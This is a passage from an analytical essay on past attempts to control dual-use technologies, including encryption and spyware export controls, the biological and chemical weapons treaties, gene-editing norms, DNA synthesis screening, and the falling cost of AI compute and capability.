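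Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, challenged the export rules in court because they required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a trial judge ruled for him in 1997 but suspended her order during the appeal. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with her. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech because they made scientists seek permission before publishing and gave officials "boundless discretion". The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules, so the ruling never became settled law. Karn had already lost a similar case. A ban on publishing AI model weights might face the same challenge, though weights look less like speech than source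 code does, since nobody writes or reads them.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1996 it stopped treating commercial encryption as a munition, and in 1998 it allowed exports of encryption with 56-bit keys. In January 2000 it lifted nearly all restrictions on retail products and openly published code, though it kept some on sales to sanctioned countries and foreign governments.

The controls never stopped a determined user from getting strong encryption. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 count of more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. On average, these companies' products were as good as American ones.

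But the controls did slow the spread of strong encryption to ordinary users. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often had to sell weaker versions abroad. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans too. As a result, for much of the decade the NSA could read what people encrypted with the default settings of popular software. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded in 1998 that the controls had done nothing noticeable for national security, but any successes would have been secret. The institute also forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and phones still accepted the weak export keys, which exposed their users' passwords to theft.

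The controls had this much effect because a few American companies supplied most of the world's software. Those companies were a chokepoint until foreign competitors caught up and the companies' own lobbying helped end the rules. Software that stays on a company's servers is easier to control than PGP was. When the United States put export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models in 2026, users lost access until the government relented (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

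### The Wassenaar list

In December 2013 governments tried to restrict the sale of hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states at the time. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and each member licenses exports under its own law. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the members added surveillance software to the lists because companies were increasingly selling it to oppressive governments that spied on dissidents.

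The new entry defined "intrusion software" as programs designed to get past detection or protection and then extract data, change it or run outside code. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, as the American Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) explained when it proposed to apply the entry. The entry did not restrict the software itself, which protected victims who might otherwise have exported it illegally by carrying an infected phone across a border.

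Security researchers objected because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to show the company how an attacker could use it, or the company may not be able to fix the flaw. On a strict reading, that explanation counted as technology for developing intrusion software and needed a licence. Companies also pay testers to attack their networks with tools that fit the definition. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that its proposal was vague, far too broad and harmful to companies that defend networks.

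Privacy International, a campaign group that had pushed for controls on surveillance exports, thought that the researchers had misread the text. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls did not restrict research into flaws or even the sale of ways to exploit them. The drafters may have meant this, but a researcher who risks prosecution will not want to rely on a favourable interpretation. There was already evidence of harm in Japan, which had adopted the entry earlier. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reports that the organisers of Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, cancelled their 2015 event there because licences were too complicated to get in time.

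The United States never put its 2015 proposal into force. Instead, it asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted information exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software controls to programs that command and control intrusion software. An American rule based on the new text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

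Even the improved list does little to limit sales, because it is not binding and each government decides which sales to approve. Israel, where several leading spyware companies are based, is not a member of the group that maintains the list. It controls spyware exports under its own law, but it licensed sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and withdrew it only after a leak exposed the company's customers.

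Germany enforced its rules more strictly. Prosecutors investigated the Munich company FinFisher over an unlicensed sale of spyware to Turkey and seized its accounts. The company shut down in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers the next year. An export control can therefore shut down a company if the company's home government wants to enforce it.

### What happened to the spyware companies

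Commercial spyware lets its customers, mostly governments, read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*).

The best phone-hacking tools are scarce, although copying them costs nothing. They rely on flaws that phone makers have not yet found, and they stop working once those flaws are fixed. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* cites offers of up to $20 million for a way into the latest phones. Customers need regular updates, so they depend on the company that sold them the tool, which other governments can pressure. Governments could not restrict PGP this way, because it kept working without Zimmermann's help.

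In November 2021 the United States put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on an export blacklist. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to them, which the government would normally refuse. In March 2024 the United States imposed financial sanctions on two people and five companies connected with Intellexa, the group behind a spyware program called Predator.

Many companies responded by changing their names or moving. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), in *Mythical Beasts*, traced 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries who took part in the trade between 1992 and 2024. They found that companies were still changing names and jurisdictions in 2024, much as before. The number of American investors in their sample rose from 11 to 31 in a year. In early 2025 an American company invested in Candiru, by then called Saito Tech. The blacklist allowed this because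 it restricts what Americans sell to a company, but not whether they invest in it.

These figures may overstate how well the industry survived, because Graham and colleagues counted an entity as still active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed. Some of the apparent growth also comes from better searching. But other companies are probably missing from the data, because resellers hide who is selling what. In Mexico alone, the researchers identified ten intermediaries, some of which seem to have used misleading contracts to conceal that they were selling Pegasus.

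Predator is the only spyware whose activity researchers measured before and after sanctions. The security company Recorded Future tracks the servers that Predator's operators use, and two news reports draw on its data. The Record's *Predator spyware rebounds even after sanctions* describes a brief fall in 2024 followed by a recovery. According to CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks*, activity was still below its earlier level in 2025, although the researchers had found a new customer in Mozambique. The operators had become better at hiding their servers, so the real fall may be smaller than the measured one. Predator's maker, Intellexa, also relied on front companies. One was registered in Dubai as a cybersecurity consultancy and probably shipped Intellexa's products to customers.

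Britain and France are trying diplomacy through the Pall Mall Process, launched in 2024. Its first product was a voluntary code for governments, which 27 countries have signed. In November 2026 it added guidelines for companies on vetting customers, building in safeguards and stopping sales where serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 of the 43 countries at the meeting endorsed the guidelines, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Campaigners had asked for compulsory kill switches to let vendors disable a tool when a customer misused it. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, quotes an analyst who says there is no clear way to track what governments have done to keep their promises.

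Israel and India, where many of the vendors are based, do not take part. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that countries that signed the code for governments had changed their behaviour. One reason may be that the governments writing these rules also buy the tools. Alexandra Paulus, a German security analyst whom Panagiotopoulos interviewed, doubts that countries with weaker intelligence services will accept outside checks on a capability they consider important.

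### Why no treaty counts cyber weapons

The United Nations has permanent talks on computer security, but they do not address numerical limits. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the July 2026 session covered threats, voluntary norms, international law, help for less experienced countries, and measures to build confidence, such as a directory of officials to contact in a crisis.

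Suppose two rivals agreed to keep no more than 100 hacking tools each. An inspector might find 100 files on one server, but she couldn't tell from this whether there were copies elsewhere. Inspectors who watch a country cut up a missile know it has one fewer, but a country that deletes a file in front of them may have kept a copy.

Inspection would also destroy the value of the tools. An inspector who examines one can work out which flaw it exploits, and her government can then repair its own computers. New START inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how they worked. The nearest equivalent for software is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file that identifies it without revealing its contents. But changing one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and inspectors with a list of 100 fingerprints cannot tell whether a 101st tool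 exists. AI models that can find software flaws make any count even less useful, because a state could quickly replace the tools it declared.

A hacking tool that the NSA lost illustrates both problems. The agency had reportedly used it to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before learning of a theft and warning Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The patch blocked it, but many owners had not updated their computers. In May, attackers built the published code into WannaCry, malicious software that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

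An agreement could restrict how states use hacking tools instead of counting the tools, but a state that was attacked would then have to establish who did it. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. Intelligence agencies often suspect a culprit much sooner, but they may need time to gather evidence that will persuade allies without exposing their sources.

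In September 2015, the United States and China each promised not to steal the other's trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye recorded a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Police can make hacking more expensive and less reliable even though they cannot remove the tools. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 websites that sold attacks designed to knock other sites offline. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that such attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. This suggests the sites' customers reacted more to losing their suppliers than to the threat of punishment.

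Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, have also lost income. In February 2024 police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang. The research company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. More victims were also refusing to pay, so it is hard to say how much the police operation contributed to the fall.

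Lawsuits can restrain spyware companies where diplomacy has not. In May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million for using WhatsApp's systems to infect phones. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The order leaves NSO free to look for flaws in other products. The European Union is trying to reduce the number of flaws with a 2024 law that makes manufacturers responsible for their software's security, but the law is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

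Criminal cases against spyware executives are rare and slow. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian. They face up to eight years in prison. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist whose phone was infected with Intellexa's Predator spyware, waited almost five years for a ruling. By then Recorded Future had found signs of Predator operators in more than a dozen countries.

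## How far have rules held back gene editing and biological weapons?

Bacteria and viruses also make copies of themselves, although people need a laboratory and some skill to grow them on purpose. Biology is therefore harder to control than uranium but easier to control than software. Governments have banned biological weapons, scientists have agreed not to try certain experiments, and companies that make DNA to order check some of their orders. People have evaded all three kinds of rule. Yet biological attacks are rare, and only one scientist has announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

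### One ban with inspectors and one without

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Both forbid members to develop, make or stockpile the weapons, and nearly every country has joined them. The chemical treaty set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to carry out inspections. The biological treaty has no inspectors, only a support unit of four people in Geneva and a yearly exchange of information that many members ignore. A member that suspects another of breaking the biological treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

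OPCW inspectors watched members destroy all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Members must also declare ordinary factories that make, process or consume certain toxic chemicals, and inspectors visit them to confirm that the declarations are complete and accurate, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 of these visits a year. Chemical companies had helped test the inspection procedures while governments were still negotiating the treaty. They also had a commercial reason to support it, because members restrict sales of some chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

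The chemical industry is getting harder to inspect. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* reports that the main database of chemicals grows by 15,000 substances a day and already includes some more poisonous than nerve agents. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but routine inspections follow lists that governments mostly drew up in the early 1990s. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of inspectors at about 100.

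Routine visits have the same weakness as the old nuclear safeguards in Iraq, because a cheater can use a building it has not declared. The negotiators knew this, so they added challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The suspected country cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection.

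No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria was the obvious candidate. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a house in Douma, killing about 43 people. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory". Members relied instead on fact-finding missions and a new team with authority to name culprits. In 2023 that team blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack.

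A government that demands a challenge inspection risks appearing to clear the suspect if the inspectors find nothing, and the suspect may demand an inspection in return. In this case, Russia was also protecting Syria. The power to inspect may still have deterred someone, but a state has little reason to fear an inspection it expects nobody to demand.

### The Soviet programme

When diplomats wrote the biological weapons treaty, inspections seemed impossible to get and not very necessary. The Soviet Union refused to have inspectors on its soil. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable weapons.

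Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. Together with the military laboratories, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and prepared weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise.

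In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, giving other governments a strong clue that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

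Inspections might not have proved a violation. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes by agreement. They saw a chamber built for explosions and production equipment on a larger scale than the declared research seemed to need. Their hosts gave an innocent explanation for everything, and the experts left convinced of the violation but unable to prove it.

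### Why nobody can keep accounts of germs

The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on does not work for living things. A laboratory worker can remove a few cells without a measurable loss, and the cells will multiply. The owner of an illegal stock can destroy it quickly and start again later. Most dangerous germs exist in nature, and hospitals and vaccine makers keep them for good reasons.

Laboratories are also small and numerous, and they look alike from outside. In about 1999 the Pentagon had a small plant built in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to test whether intelligence agencies could detect such a project. The plant made only harmless bacteria, and the purchases reportedly attracted no attention. Inspectors therefore have to judge what a laboratory is for, by asking whether its stated work explains its staff, equipment and secrecy.

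From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and by spring 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited a few randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated a suspected violation if enough members agreed.

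In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no revision would make it acceptable. It argued that inspectors would miss cheaters but expose trade secrets and defence research. American drug companies had similar worries after Russian officials inspected Pfizer plants in the 1990s under a separate agreement. European governments replied that visits would be useful even without proving guilt, because a cheater would have to keep up a false story in front of experts who could come back. The Americans were probably right that a single visit would rarely settle a case, but they were comparing the protocol with reliable verification when the real alternative was no verification.

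The members did not return to the subject seriously until a conference in 2022, when they set up a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the conference's chair, the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, on ending "a 21-year-old deadlock". The group failed to agree on its final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By August 2026 the delegates had settled nearly all the text, but Bencini warned that the process could collapse if they missed the deadline. Their last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). Even an agreement would produce only a body for scientific advice, another for technical cooperation, and more talks about verification.

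CBW Events (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, as many had feared. The treaty has certainly helped to make the weapons shameful, since no government now admits to having them. But Nixon's advisers had doubted the weapons' military value before the treaty existed, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint the treaty caused.

### Asilomar

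Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a treaty. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US government turned their conclusions into rules for scientists with federal grants. It later relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than expected.

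As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. It helped that the field was small, the pause was short and covered a clear list of experiments, and hardly anybody was making money from the technique yet. A scientist who ignored it would have had trouble getting published or funded.

The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, in part to apply the new genetics to weapons. The scientists' code of conduct relied on their wanting each other's good opinion, so it did not restrain a secret military programme.

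### He Jiankui's babies

The refusal to edit human embryos to start pregnancies has lasted longer and faced a harder test. Changes made in an embryo, including mistakes, pass to that person's children. In 2012 scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and editing soon became cheap enough for thousands of laboratories. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it.

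In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but they gained little from the editing because clinics could already safely prevent a father from infecting his child. The editing also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that He wanted to copy, and it may have changed only some of the girls' cells.

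Oversight did not detect He Jiankui's project to edit human embryos. He used a forged ethics approval, and several American scientists who knew about his plans did not report him to the authorities. The journalist Antonio Regalado discovered the project in a public register of medical trials, and He Jiankui then released videos he had already prepared. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. By then a third edited child had been born. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to research.

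The norm neither prevented nor detected the breach, but it did affect what other scientists did afterwards. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he also wanted to produce edited babies, but his country's health ministry called this premature and he does not seem to have gone ahead. Nobody has confirmed another such birth in the eight years since He's announcement, although many fertility clinics could find the necessary expertise.

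This record is weaker evidence than it looks. He Jiankui was exposed because he wanted to be famous, whereas a private clinic with rich clients would keep quiet. People have also given up very little by following the norm, because most couples who carry an inherited disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A rule that one person breaks may still be a good rule if the breach harms three children, but the same record would be disastrous for a rule about pathogens.

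Companies have begun to test the norm openly. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Another American company, Preventive, said in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for similar research. US law allows such laboratory work if the money is private, but since 2015 Congress has included a clause in its yearly spending laws that stops the drug regulator from considering a trial that would lead to a birth. In 2025, three international societies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Companies that want legal approval have to publish their evidence, which makes them easier to watch than He Jiankui was, but they can lobby to have the clause removed.

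### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses only one of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems might not recognise it and that viruses and other natural enemies could not attack it, so it might spread without limit. They asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the signatories, had been working towards making one and had stopped.

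The proposal put mirror bacteria at least ten years away, but it was written before AI models began to speed up research as they do now. Restraint requires little sacrifice at this stage because no company depends on the organism, and the proposal still lets scientists make single mirror molecules for medicines. A military programme could ignore the proposal, as Biopreparat ignored Asilomar, but it would have much less published work to build on.

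### Checking orders for DNA

Rules are more practical to enforce at the point where a genetic sequence on a computer is made into DNA. Most biologists order their DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

Screening started as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a supplier that had not checked the customer properly. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on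 common checks. By 2024 the big companies commonly screened their orders, but Mehta and Hopkins found that smaller ones did so inconsistently.

The checks did not always work either. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology once ordered disguised pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 delivered them.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced an earlier federal framework with a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for eight years and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA chain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the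 screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

But the policy does not bind private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Rules in other countries are mostly weaker or unfinished.

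| Place | Rules on DNA orders in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on buyers with federal life-science funding; in full force from October 2027 |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| European Union | Proposed law for all suppliers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
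| China | No national rule, though large suppliers such as BGI follow the consortium's code |

Mehta and Hopkins argue that an American law requiring all suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders would reach well beyond the United States. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to comply to sell to them, so the law might cover about half of global orders. A Senate bill with support from both parties would create such a requirement. Unusually, much of the industry is in favour, because responsible suppliers now compete with companies that save money by not screening. Researchers and AI developers also asked for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

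Benchtop synthesisers weaken this chokepoint because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, where no outside supplier sees the order. The new policy requires the machines to block any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026), an analysis from June, describes a bill that would stop manufacturers from making or selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the earlier federal framework. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records that the bill became law on 30 September.

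王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many older machines still in use, because the federal policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She also points out that people can alter a germ's DNA without ordering a new sequence. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubts that the policy will stop someone who splits an order among several suppliers, since each sees only its own part. NIST also has a lot of work to do quickly, with no guarantee of funding.

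AI also makes dangerous genes harder to detect with software that looks for known sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that some screening programs missed many toxin genes that AI tools had redesigned. After suppliers updated the programs, they caught most of the redesigned genes, but not all.

### Is skill the real barrier?

Rules this patchy cannot fully explain why biological attacks are so rare. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill. She studied several state programmes and found that instructions and equipment were of limited use without experienced people who worked well together. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had the documents and some of the original staff for an anthrax weapon developed at another plant, but still needed several years to produce it.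 Secrecy made the problem worse, because scientists who could not discuss their failures learned slowly from them. MacKenzie and Spinardi had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons designers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the best-known biological weapons programme outside government. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, and the police left it alone. It released what it produced in and around Tokyo, apparently without hurting anyone. But in March 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a chemical weapon. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of the cult, blamed its failures with biological weapons on gaps in expertise and erratic leadership. A better-run group might have done more with the same resources.

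The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 complicate the argument. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, had prepared them alone. He died before he could be tried, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the skill Ivins had gained from two decades of working with anthrax mattered a great deal, but he did not need a team.

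The skill required may also be falling. Companies now sell kits and services for laboratory steps that once took years to learn. Some automated laboratories can run experiments with hardly any people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI can now play a part in nearly every stage of making a biological weapon. Beginners could use a model to work out from their results what went wrong, replacing some of the help that Soviet scientists got from experienced colleagues.

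A task can still be hard with AI's help. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone still has to physically make an AI-designed sequence and test whether it works. He Jiankui's experiment shows how far published methods could take a determined outsider even before AI could help much. He had trained as a physicist and held no medical licence. With hired specialists, he edited embryos that became children, but he edited them badly. Researchers have since begun to test in laboratories how much more a novice can do with an AI model's help.

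## Which parts of AI are scarce, and which are cheap?

The number of novices who can get that kind of help depends on who can build a capable model and who can afford to run one. Only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model. Far more people can run a model that would have been near the frontier a year ago, some of them on a home computer.

### What a frontier model takes

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Much of this goes into data centres for AI. AI developers' own costs have also risen sharply. Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research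 group that tracks the industry.

Those bills cover inference and research as well as training, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what it costs to train one model. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size that outside researchers estimated for the largest run of 2025. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use for comparison, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a developer gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. The run would take 145,000 chips 100 days. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip it would cost about $700 million, and the chips and their cooling would draw some 200 megawatts. A good gaming computer would need roughly 200,000 years to do the same work.

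The developer also has to pay for experiments before the final run, and these can use more compute than the run itself. It could spread the work over several sites, but it would still need the chips. The newest sites are much larger than this example requires. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, costs roughly $40 billion to $60 billion, including its chips. Few countries have anything comparable. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

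Even fewer companies make the chips. Nvidia dominates their design, though Google is a growing competitor. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. Manufacturing remains a chokepoint despite this competition, because TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips on ASML's machines. The most advanced of these machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They produce the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and each machine costs more than $200 million.

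A regulator who counted only chips would miss part of the growth in computing power. Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65 per cent in that quarter, but their total computing power doubled. Counting only FLOP would miss part of the growth in capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

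The chokepoint may not last. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) calls the dominance of these few suppliers temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites estimates that the chokepoint has a half-life of five to ten years, though an AI model largely wrote that part of the article. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's machine. It produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip, and the people involved hoped to make one between 2028 and 2030. Even then, China would need years to manufacture advanced chips in large numbers, so five to ten years seems plausible.

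### The falling price of a given ability

After a company has built a model, the price of using its abilities drops quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $5,900 in two years and $455 in three.

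The price of some abilities has fallen even faster. In January 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent. The price had fallen 725-fold, when at 13-fold a year it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. If the rate slowed steadily between those two figures, the $1 million task would cost about $2,800 after two years. A third year at 4.7-fold would bring it to about $600, so the simple calculation is roughly right.

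*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in more than 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year, which would leave the $1 million task at about $230,000 after two years. Buyers' cost per completed task stopped falling, because companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and newer models use many more tokens to reason through each task. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another, and a second study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

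The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu follows prices across the market. Someone who wants to misuse an old ability will look for the cheapest model that has it, so Roodman and Bye's faster figure is more relevant to misuse. But benchmark questions are short and have a known right answer. A long job, such as breaking into a company's network, takes many steps, and the user pays for failed attempts too. Models may also do well on a benchmark because its questions leaked into their training data. When Zhu left out the suspect benchmarks, the estimated rate changed by an amount equal to two-thirds of the yearly fall. A 13-fold drop is therefore believable for narrow questions but probably too large for long jobs.

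### The cost of training to a given level

Someone who cannot obtain a model has to train one, and the cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen more slowly than the cost of using one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Chips have also delivered roughly 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. If both trends continued, the $700 million training run would cost about $190 million after one year, $14 million after three and $1 million after five.

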